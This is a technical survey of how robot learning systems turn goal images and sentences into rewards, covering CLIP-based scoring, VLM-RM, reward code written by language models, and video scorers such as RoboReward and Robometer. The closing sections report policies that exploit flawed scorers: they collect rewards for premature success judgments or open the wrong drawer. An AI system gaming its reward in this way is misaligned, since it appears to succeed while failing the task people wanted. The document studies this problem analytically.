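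*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one such system, whose world model learned from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The planner searches for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z is the embedding of the current image, s is the position of the gripper, P is the predicted embedding after T steps, and z_g is the embedding of the goal image. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, samples again near those, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out the first action and the planner starts over from the new image, which takes about 16 seconds per action.

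The researchers tried this in two labs that did not appear in the training video. The arm reached a pictured position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved the cup to a new place in 80% and the box in 65%. On the moving task, a policy conditioned on goal images, trained for comparison, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. But moving an object took three goal images, which showed it in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The person therefore had to break the task into stages and provide an image of each, which begins to resemble a demonstration.

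*V-JEPA 2* reports that its system is sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before settling on one. It also reports that planning over long periods is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The researchers add that people may find it more natural to state goals in other forms, such as language.

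Intermediate images are needed even when prediction is perfect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and calculated the distance to the target from the true positions of the robot's hand and the objects. With the planner looking five steps ahead, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The distance was misleading because a gripper may have to move away from the target to get into position for a grasp. When the learned model was used to plan closing a drawer, with the target twenty steps away, the score ranked an expert's actions below about three quarters of random ones.

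Mylonas and Spyropoulos found the same problem in a simulated room divided by a wall, where a ball close to the goal but on the wrong side looks almost right. They kept the encoder and added a small network that adjusts its embeddings. If the ball passed through position e and later through position l on a successful trip to goal g, training minimises

max(0, m + c(l, g) − c(e, g))

where c is the adjusted distance and m is a small margin. The loss is 0 only if the later position is closer to the goal by at least m. The system first practised from starting points near the goal, where the unadjusted distance works well, and then from farther and farther away. Success rose from 27 to 49 out of 50 cases, and from 6 to 24 out of the 25 in which the ball started in the other room. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots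 that travel to a photographed place, training the cost to rise steadily as the robot strays from its route.

These corrections make the distance a better measure of progress towards the picture, but they don't determine which parts of the picture matter. The method of Mylonas and Spyropoulos also needs a signal that the ball has arrived, which is easy to get from a simulator but which a person with a few photographs doesn't have.

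Alrasheed and colleagues also tested how the choice of goal image affects success. In their main tests, the goal image was the last frame of an expert completing the task in the same episode, with every object starting in the same place. A user would seldom have such an image, since taking it means doing the task first. When the image came from another episode, where the objects could be in different positions, success fell from 30% to 25% for a planner that looked five steps ahead, and from 52% to 32% for one that looked thirty steps ahead. The thirty-step planner may have lost more because it was better at reproducing details of the image that no longer applied.

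One remedy is to make a goal image that fits the current scene. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) mentions SuSIE, which edits the current camera image to show the next stage of the task. If the edit changes only the relevant object, the lamp and the wall still match the scene, and one image can replace a varied set. The image generator then has to have learned which details the goal leaves free.

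In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) replace the goal image with a target position and orientation for the object, and compute the goal embedding from that target and the current embedding. They argue that comparing embeddings still means comparing appearances, whereas success in moving objects depends on where things are. Their method specifies the goal precisely, but the person has to supply coordinates, and the system needs training data labelled with them. In *PILOT* (2026), the person gives only a written instruction, and a video model generates intermediate images that the planner uses as goals.

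## How is a sentence turned into a reward?

A system can compare a camera image with a sentence much as it does with a goal image, by measuring how close their embeddings are, but it needs a text encoder as well as an image encoder. The best-known vision-language model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training).

### How CLIP learns to match words and pictures

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet. They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each, which stopped common subjects from crowding out rare ones.

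Training uses batches of N = 32,768 pairs. The image encoder turns every picture in the batch into a vector, and the text encoder does the same with every text. The model then computes the cosine similarity cᵢⱼ between picture i and text j, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch contains over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. For each picture i, training reduces the loss

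Lᵢ = −log [exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/τ)]

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text among all the texts in the batch. A second loss uses the same calculation for each text over all the pictures, and training minimises the average of the two.

The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. CLIP learns τ during training, but Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01. At that value, a text with similarity 0.30 gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability of a text with similarity 0.20. CLIP can therefore give almost all the probability to one text when its similarity is only 0.1 higher. A reward that uses the similarity itself lacks this amplification, so the gap between success and failure may be small compared with the changes caused by lighting or camera angle.

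CLIP's training also determines which pictures it can score accurately. Radford and colleagues write that the training data is meant to be so varied that little is unfamiliar to the model. They call this a naive assumption and say it doesn't solve the underlying problem of models failing on unfamiliar data. The training data contained almost no pictures like the handwritten digits in a standard test. CLIP recognised only 88% of those digits, fewer than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels.

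The researchers also found that CLIP classified images more accurately from the class names alone than when they fitted a classifier to a few example images per class, using the same image encoder. This result comes from image classification, where no policy searches for the model's errors, and the researchers warn that many visual concepts are hard to specify in text alone.

### Similarity as a reward

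The simplest reward for a sentence l and a camera image o is their cosine similarity:

r(o) = φ_T(l) · φ_I(o) / (‖φ_T(l)‖ ‖φ_I(o)‖)

Here φ_T is the text encoder and φ_I is the image encoder. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with skills at several levels, gives the same formula for goal images, with the picture's vector in place of the sentence's. The formula is also nearly the same as the distance reward for goal images. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a policy that raises the similarity lowers the distance. Only the target has changed, because it now comes from a sentence that doesn't mention the lamp or the wall.

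Mahmoudieh and colleagues tried this reward on a simulated pendulum with the goal text "inverted pendulum". The score rose as the pendulum swung towards upright from either side. They also used the reward to train a policy to balance a double pendulum, which has two joined rods. Averaged over three runs, the policy did slightly better than one trained on the simulator's own reward. The researchers attribute this to chance, and suggest that the simulator's reward was tuned for learners that receive the true state instead of images.

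The second goal was a yellow object close to a blue one. The score rose as the blue object approached, then dipped in the picture where the two were closest. A policy trained on this score would get more reward by stopping just short of the goal. The same reward failed in all three robot tasks, which were pushing one puck close to another, stacking one block on another, and placing one block to the right of another.

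This is likely because of how CLIP is trained. To pick out the right text for an image from a batch of 32,768 unrelated ones, it is usually enough to recognise the objects in the image. A batch will seldom contain both "a cup on a plate" and "a cup beside a plate", so the model rarely has to tell them apart. "Inverted pendulum", by contrast, names an object. Radford and colleagues found related weaknesses in CLIP, which was poor at counting objects and could be close to random at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph.

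### Captions written by rule

Mahmoudieh and colleagues concluded that CLIP could say what was in the picture but not how the things were arranged. They therefore used CLIP to find the objects, and wrote rules to describe the arrangement. The result is their Zero-Shot Reward Model, where "zero-shot" means that it needs no examples of the task. They build it as follows:

1. The robot arm moves at random among randomly placed objects while cameras record images.
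2. For each object phrase, such as "red block", a technique called Grad-CAM produces a saliency map. This is a heat map of the image that shows which regions contribute most to CLIP's match with the phrase. The hottest point becomes the object's position, in pixels.
3. Rules compare the positions and select a relation.
4. A text generator combines the phrases and the relation into a caption, such as "a yellow block on top of a red block".
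5. A model with CLIP's design trains on these images and captions, using the same contrastive loss.

They chose saliency maps because Mask R-CNN, an ordinary object detector, did not detect the blocks without extra training on pictures from the simulator. The table gives some of the rules, where (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are the positions of the two objects and each ε is a threshold.

| Caption | Rule | Camera |
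|---|---|---|
| Object 1 on the left of object 2 | x₁ is less than x₂ | Front |
| Object 1 on top of object 2 | x₁ and x₂ differ by less than ε₁, and y₁ is above y₂ by less than ε₂ | Front |
| Object 1 behind object 2 | x₁ is less than x₂ | Left side |
| Object 1 close to object 2 | The distance between them is less than ε | Front, tilted down 45° |
| Object 1 inside object 2 | The distance is less than a much smaller ε | Front, tilted down 45° |

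These rules define the words only roughly. A block counts as left of another even if it is at the far end of the table. "Inside" means only that the centres of the two objects nearly coincide in the image, so a ball that the gripper holds between the camera and a cup could count as inside it. Any such mistake passes into the captions and from there into the reward.

The new model could use the similarity between the image and the goal sentence as the reward, as with CLIP, but a reward of 1 or 0 worked better. The system compares the camera image with the goal sentence and with a set of negative sentences that describe other outcomes. The reward is 1 if the goal sentence has the highest similarity and 0 otherwise. This removes the need to choose a threshold. It also removes some unwanted variation, because a change in lighting that lowers every similarity equally doesn't change the reward.

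The researchers started the new model from CLIP's trained encoders, but they report that training it from scratch on the generated captions also worked well. In that case, CLIP's broader training influences the new model only through the saliency maps. There is no reason to expect a model trained from scratch on pictures of blocks on one table to apply the word "block" correctly in a kitchen.

### A draw with goal images

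On the pushing, stacking and placing tasks, Mahmoudieh and colleagues compared their reward with one based on the objects' true coordinates and with the goal classifier VICE. All three worked about equally well, averaged over three training runs per task. A policy trained with a curiosity reward, given for reaching situations it could not predict, learned to push the pucks together but then began to separate them again. It did not learn the other two tasks.

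With three runs per task, a moderate difference between the methods could easily go unnoticed. Still, the reward computed from a sentence and camera images came close to the one computed from exact coordinates, which is a considerable achievement.

The tie with VICE does not test the paper's claim that goal images need to cover every variation of the goal, because VICE's images already covered what the tasks varied. They were true goal images of the same tasks, with the same blocks and the same simulator in which the policy then practised. To test the claim, the researchers would have to collect goal images in one setting, change something irrelevant, such as the table or the shape of the blocks, and check whether the reward from the sentence still worked when VICE's classifier failed.

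Besides the sentence, someone also had to supply the object phrases in advance, write the rules and their thresholds, and place the cameras the rules required. Most of this work is reusable, since one rule for "on top of" works for every pair of objects, whereas VICE needs new goal images for each task. For a single task, though, it may well be more work than taking photographs.

### Eighteen tasks and an unseen colour

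The second experiment tested whether a policy could follow sentences about a new colour. Mahmoudieh and colleagues made 18 training tasks by combining three relations (left of, right of, on top of) with the six ordered pairs of different colours from red, green and yellow blocks. They trained a separate policy for each task with the sentence reward, then trained their single text-conditioned policy on 50 recorded attempts per task. The 18 test tasks paired a blue block with a red, green or yellow one. Blue blocks had not appeared in the texts or images used to train the text-conditioned policy.

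They compared it with two other policies trained on the same recordings. One received no information about the task, and the other received a task code, a number from 0 to 17. Since the new tasks had no codes, the system used CLIP's text encoder to find the training sentence closest to the new one and gave the policy that sentence's code. For "a blue block on the right of a yellow block", this was the code for a red block on the right of a yellow block.

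Each score in the table is the number of steps, out of at most 100, during which the blocks were in the correct arrangement. The simulator counted these steps using the blocks' true positions. In the last two columns, the blocks started from a range of positions twice as wide as in training.

| Policy input | Training tasks | Tasks with blue | Training tasks, wider starts | Tasks with blue, wider starts |
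|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 17.91 | 14.82 | 14.81 | 10.79 |
| Image and task code | 26.71 | 17.20 | 17.03 | 11.74 |
| Image and sentence | 29.89 | 22.41 | 21.14 | 15.69 |

On the tasks with blue, the score was 22.41 with the sentence and 17.20 with the codes. From the wider starting positions, the scores were 15.69 and 11.74. Both differences are at least three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the policy that didn't know its task scored 14.82, because it sometimes happened to move blocks correctly. Compared with that policy, the sentence added 7.6 points and the codes added 2.4.

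Using a block of a new colour lowered the sentence policy's score by 25%, while starting the blocks in a wider range of positions than in training lowered its score on familiar tasks by 29%. Language helps the policy identify the right block, but it does not help the arm reach positions it never practised.

This experiment used a conditioned policy, so it supports the view that sentences carry over to new objects but provides little evidence about whether a reward made from sentences would also carry over.

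### Using CLIP without retraining

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) returned to the plain similarity reward with a method they call VLM-RM, described in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a large enough CLIP model needs no retraining, and that the earlier method's generated captions are an unnecessary complication.

They add one optional step, for which the person writes a second sentence, the baseline. It describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the vectors of the goal sentence, the baseline and the camera image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line that passes through b and g. The reward is

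R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity.

The effect is easier to see if the image vector is split into two parts. Let t be its position along the line, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, and let d be its distance from the line. The formula then becomes

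R = 1 − ½ [(1 − t)² ‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)² d²]

The first term in the brackets measures how far the picture still is from the goal in the direction that separates "kneeling" from not kneeling. The second contains everything else in the picture, such as the colour of the floor. At α = 0.5, the second term has a quarter of its original weight, and at α = 1 it disappears. The aim is to make the reward invariant to these other features by writing one more sentence instead of collecting varied images.

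However, the direction from one sentence to the other may leave out something that matters, and α = 1 then removes that as well. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α gave a better reward than either extreme.

They began with two standard control problems. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and an episode normally ends when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward, even a constant one, would teach balancing, because a longer episode collects more of it. The researchers removed the rule so that the policy could learn only from differences in the CLIP reward, and it balanced the pole in every test for most values of α. In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill. When the simulator drew the scene as a plain line drawing, the reward was highest in roughly the right place but so uneven elsewhere that training failed. After the researchers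 gave the hill and car realistic textures, the policy succeeded in every test for most values of α.

### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses. For each pose, the researchers used the first sentence they tried, with no baseline sentence, and trained four policies. They then watched 100 episodes of the policy with the highest CLIP reward and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time.

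| Goal sentence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
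| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

These rates are for the best policy for each pose, so they don't show how often a training run works. One of the researchers judged all the episodes, which they acknowledge might bias the results. Still, it would be hard to write a reward function for the lotus position by hand, and a description of about six words was enough here.

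Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the robot's feet are round. They think the other two failures come from CLIP. A robot with its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and CLIP may not distinguish the two. Neither changing the wording nor adding the baseline sentence helped much. The successful poses change the outline of the whole body, whereas the failed arm poses depend on the position of two small hands. This fits the earlier failure with pucks, where the picture also changed very little between a nearly correct result and a correct one.

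The reward also depended heavily on how the scene looked. In the simulator's original colours, the kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. The colours are irrelevant to whether a robot is kneeling, and the sentence doesn't mention them. The researchers could solve the problem by recolouring the simulation, but the owner of a real kitchen would have to take the room as it is. However, a photograph of a real kitchen probably resembles CLIP's training pictures more than a simulator image does.

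### Larger models

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling task with four sizes of CLIP. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100%, over two training runs, with the largest model publicly available at the time.

They also tested each model without training a policy, by comparing its rewards with human labels on stored images. They measured disagreement as √(1 − ρ)/√2, where ρ is the correlation between the rewards and the labels. This is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 if the two are uncorrelated. Disagreement fell steadily as model size increased, with no sudden change where the success rate jumped from 0% to 100%.

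Training produces the right pose only if the reward model scores it higher than every other pose the policy can reach. A model's average agreement with the labels can keep improving while it still scores some crouch above kneeling, and training will find that crouch. Once the model scores every other reachable pose below kneeling, the policy changes completely. If this explanation is right, tests on stored images can show which of two models is better, but not whether the better one is good enough to train on.

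The researchers expect larger models to remove most of the failures they saw, but not every error, because a sentence may not contain enough information about what the person wants. They say this risk grows with the complexity of the task, and they advise separate monitoring of any robot trained this way.

### Penalising resemblance to the start

A more recent method replaces the baseline sentence with a picture that the system takes itself. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score each camera image s by

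Φ(s) = 0.7 · sim(s, goal sentence) − 0.3 · sim(s, s₀)

where sim is CLIP's cosine similarity and s₀ is the first image of the episode. The score rises as the image comes to fit the sentence and as it stops resembling the start. The reward adds a bonus that grows as the score nears a level the user has set for completion.

The test of the CLIP score used 24 images from six successful episodes of five simulated tasks. The images showed each episode at the start, one third done, two thirds done and finished. That gave 18 steps forward, and the score rose in 13 of them (72%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. In an alternative method, a vision-language model described each image and a text encoder compared the description with the goal. This method got 12 of the 18 steps right. A difference of one step is too small to show which method is more accurate, but CLIP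 took about 5 milliseconds per image and the captioning model about 2 seconds. Scoring two million training steps one at a time would take under three hours with CLIP and over six weeks with the captioning model.

The score also rose from the first image to the last in all six episodes, but this is weak evidence that it measures progress, because the penalty for similarity to the first image rewards almost any change. The first image has a similarity of 1 with itself. If that falls to 0.9 in a later image, the score gains 0.03, and the match with the sentence would have to worsen by more than 0.04 to cancel the gain. Knocking the cube off the table also changes the image, so it could also raise the score. All the test images came from successful episodes, so the test could not show whether the score also rises during failures. Even in these episodes, it rose at every step in only two of the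 six.

The score was least dependable for small objects. In one task, the robot pushes a peg about 2 cm long into a hole. The peg covers about 7 pixels in the 224 by 224 pixel image that CLIP receives. This version of CLIP divides the image into 32-pixel squares, so the peg takes up less than one square. The score was more dependable for opening a drawer, which changes a large part of the image.

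When given an instruction such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", the captioning models tended to repeat it in their descriptions before the robot had done anything, which raised the score. The researchers therefore described the finished state instead, as in "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

Zhang and colleagues trained policies by adding their reward to a dense reward that people had already written for the task. A four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster and more reliably with both rewards than with the hand-written one alone. This shows that the sentence supplied useful extra guidance, but not that it could have been enough by itself, although the "Zero" in the name refers to the absence of hand-written rewards.

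### Writing the reward as code

A language model can also turn a sentence into a reward by writing a program, without comparing words and pictures. In *MLREF* (2026), for example, the model is given a description of the task and writes a reward function that takes variables from the environment as inputs. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a system called Eureka, which repeatedly revises such programs based on training results, beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4o split each task into stages and write a function Φ that measures progress through them. The reward for moving from state s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a bonus for success. Over five training runs, success rates were near 100% on two difficult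 tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, while the methods they compared it with stayed below 15%. When they used Φ itself as the reward, the total reward kept rising during training while the success rate fell. A robot can collect that reward at every step by waiting in a state of high progress, whereas the difference gives reward only for moving forward and subtracts it if the robot retreats. Such code can define "close to" exactly, which CLIP could not. But it reads positions from the simulator, so a robot that has only a camera would still need a way to find the objects in the image.

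## How well do current models judge a sentence in an unfamiliar scene?

CLIP outputs a single score for how well a sentence matches an image. A generative vision-language model takes text and images and outputs text, so it can answer questions about a robot's attempt. It receives the instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", a video of the attempt, and a question about whether the robot succeeded or how far it got. Its answer becomes the reward. Because the model receives the whole attempt rather than a single image, it can in principle distinguish a drawer the robot opened from one that was already open.

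### From a video to a number

The simplest test is to ask a model whether an attempt succeeded, yes or no. *VLAW* (2026) reports that the answers could be overly optimistic, with a noticeable number of false positives, or failures judged as successes. The paper instead counted a success only when the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this produced far fewer false positives.

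*TOPReward* (2026) uses such a probability as the reward itself. It asks a model whether the video shows the task completed and takes the log-probability of the answer "true". It repeats this for longer and longer stretches of the video to get a score at each moment. An earlier method, GVL, asks the model to estimate the progress shown in each frame, but shuffles the frames first so that the model can't just give later ones higher numbers. According to *TOPReward*, GVL works much better with Google's Gemini than with open models, which may understand the video but have trouble writing a well-formatted list of accurate numbers.

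These three methods rely mainly on what a model learned from general data. Other methods train the model specifically to score robots, which requires videos of failure as well as success.

### Making failures out of successes

Most robot datasets consist of demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, so they contain few negative examples. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created negative examples from the successful demonstrations.

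They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from 22 types of robot. They added RoboArena, in which people gave robots tasks in many different places and graded the attempts, including real failures. Every example received a score for how the attempt ended:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal changed.
- 2: there was a small but insufficient change.
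- 3: there was good progress, but the result missed a major requirement or more than one requirement.
- 4: the result missed one minor requirement.
- 5: the result met every requirement.

The first way to manufacture a failure keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video shows a success for that instruction, partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf", and no progress for "clean the pot on the stove". The researchers automated this in four steps:

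1. GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, describes the video.
2. It plans instructions for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. A small language model, Qwen3, writes the instructions.
4. GPT-5 mini checks them against the video and the scale, and rejects any set that is inconsistent.

The second way keeps the instruction but cuts the video off before the robot has finished. Together with the originals, these examples came to 54,135. The researchers used 45,072 of them to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They left the part that encodes images unchanged, so training only altered how the models judged the encoded images.

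*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on over a million recordings, including many failures that nobody had graded. It is hard to judge whether a failed attempt got 30% or 50% of the way, but easy to see that a successful one was better. The model therefore learns to pick the better of two videos, as well as to estimate progress in a successful one. It also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction, where the correct progress is 0 throughout, and on successful videos that run backwards from some point, as if the robot were undoing its work.

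Adding manufactured failures to the training data greatly reduced error on Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The 4B model's average error was 1.45 points on the five-point scale without them and 0.85 with the full training set. Before any robot training, its error was 1.03, so training on mostly successful examples made it worse. But on RoboArena, where the failures were real, the error was 0.80 without the manufactured failures and 0.81 with them. Much of the gain may come from training on the same kinds of artificial failure that the rest of the benchmark contains.

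### Twenty-two models on one benchmark

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples in 23 groups. One person checked each example and discarded it if the score didn't fit the video. None of the original task descriptions appear in the training set, but every group draws on a source that also supplied training data. The benchmark therefore tests the two RoboReward models on new instructions, mostly with familiar robots and cameras.

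Lee and colleagues compared 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If scores from 1 to 5 were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. Four models did worse. The RoboReward 8B model did best, with an error of 0.67, and the 4B model came fourth. The other models all date from 2025, so the ranking doesn't include the stronger general models released since.

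GPT-5 mini came second, but it had helped select the manufactured examples, and the people who checked them saw its reasoning. Examples it misjudged were therefore less likely to be kept. On RoboArena, where people had assigned the original scores, it came fifth, behind the untrained 8B version of Qwen3-VL.

The averages hide large differences between groups, as the table shows for five of the models. In "pick and place", a single arm moves objects on tables and in kitchens. In "pushing", an arm moves objects without grasping them. In "table and coffee", an arm sets a table or uses a coffee machine, and in "towel", two arms reach for a towel and unfold it.

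| Model | All groups | RoboArena | Pick and place | Pushing | Table and coffee | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.37 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 2.07 |

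RoboReward 8B's error was 14 times as large on the towel as on pick and place. It had the lowest error of all 22 models in only nine of the 23 groups. Robot training reduced Qwen3-VL's error in 19 groups but raised it in three, including the towel and the coffee machine. Those two groups had fewer than 170 training examples each, but another group with only 97 had an error of 0.49, so a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the failures. Every model had an average error of at least 1 on the towel.

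The overall average is therefore a poor guide for a user with a new kitchen. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead by a wide margin in the coffee-machine results, while RoboReward 8B leads by a similar margin in the pushing results. The user would need some labelled attempts from that kitchen to find out which model to trust there.

### Training robots with the scores

Lee and colleagues first used three simulated tasks to decide what kind of score to train for. They trained models to predict whether the robot succeeded, its progress on a continuous scale, or its progress on a five-point scale, and then used each model's predictions to improve a robot policy. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while predicted success or failure worked much worse. More accurate models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

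They then trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to open a drawer, both in settings absent from the training data. The learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves an existing policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. The table gives success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
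| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 trials, the gaps between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for RoboReward's 40-point gap with Gemini on the monkey task, and Google had trained that version of Gemini for robotics. A sentence and a general scorer were enough to improve a real policy in an unfamiliar setting, which is stronger evidence for language rewards than any of the results with simulated poses and blocks. However, the experiment only replaced the person who judges each attempt. It still required a picture of the finished task, because the existing policy received its task as a goal image.

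Gemini's mistakes included giving 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked for a description of the closed-drawer video, the model correctly listed the objects but described a firm grasp and a pull, neither of which was clearly visible. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers the usual course of events from partial evidence.

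### Tests with new robots and rooms

Liang and colleagues built a test from 976 recordings made at three institutions. None of the compared models had trained on these recordings, which cover five types of robot and human hands. Three of those six are missing from Robometer's training data. The table gives two results for each scorer. The first is the correlation between score and time in successful attempts. The second measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

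| Scorer | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward, using Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure rewards any score that rises steadily with time, so even a clock would get a perfect 1. ReWiND is a small network that learns progress from forward and rewound videos. Its scores rose somewhat with time but were useless for telling failures from successes. When Liang and colleagues trained their own model only on successful videos with progress labels, it scored 0.93 on the first measure and 0.31 on the second.

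Part of Robometer's lead comes from its data. When trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own, it scored 0.55 for ranking, only slightly above RoboReward 4B. The RoboReward models may also score somewhat lower because their whole-number scores often tie. On a real arm, training with Robometer raised success at one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object.

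*FLORA* (2026) introduces a newer scorer whose correlation with time reaches 0.996 on unfamiliar data. Recognising failure remains much harder. In a separate test, the scorer identified 53.3% of the steps at which something went wrong, but it also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. No other model in the comparison identified more than 11.7% of the steps at which something went wrong.

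The available test videos may still be too easy. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sweeps a rag across a table but leaves the stain. A score that tracks motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos would still rise. The paper's benchmark therefore uses 1,117 complete recordings of trained policies, including their natural failures, retries and recoveries. *FailBench* (2026) draws some of its failures and successes in matched pairs from the same robot set-up and task, so that a model can't use the setting to tell them apart.

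### Why false positives do more harm

A scorer that rejects a success (a false negative) wastes a good attempt, while one that accepts a failure (a false positive) teaches the robot to repeat a bad one. The difference matters most early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A scorer that misses 10% of successes but accepts no failures gives nine rewards, all for successes. A scorer that accepts every success and 10% of failures gives 109 rewards, 99 of them for failures.

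*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested how reward errors affect learning by randomly flipping a simulator's correct rewards, with false positives and false negatives in separate sets of runs. Learning suffered much more when failures were sometimes rewarded than when successes sometimes went unrewarded.

A real scorer tends to accept the same kind of failure every time rather than make random mistakes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, used video games to test the effect of fixed errors. One agent earned only some of the rewards it was due for reaching the places named in its instructions. Another earned all of them, plus small one-off rewards at places unrelated to the instructions. The false rewards did more damage than the missing ones. The two kinds of error were not equal in size, so this shows which is worse but not by how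 much.

Huang and colleagues also trained agents with rewards based on embedding similarity. In all three games, these agents did worse than agents with no added reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to fetch a key but earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. The average score rose by 67% for one reward model and 22% for another when each reward was given only once, above a strict threshold, and was reduced for instructions that the scorer matched too often. However, results in one game got worse.

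A scorer can also be too strict. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a paper on language models, describes a checker that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, so the error only delayed it. But if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject. Similarly, a robot would have nothing to learn from in a dim room if its scorer never recognised success there.

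### The wrong drawer

Exploitation is most obvious when the reward rises but the robot never succeeds. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports this for a policy trained only on a vision-language model's judgments. The model often signaled success before the task was complete, and the policy collected those rewards without ever completing the task.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind that is harder to notice. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before the extra training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The table shows the change in each figure, in percentage points.

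| Reward used in training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's true measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer scored a success above a failure involving the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The usual test of the scorer, which compares a random success with a random failure, does not reveal this weakness. Robometer scored the success higher in 85% of those comparisons, but most of the failures were attempts in which little happened, and these raised the average because they are easy to recognise. Someone who watched only the success rate would also conclude that the training had worked.

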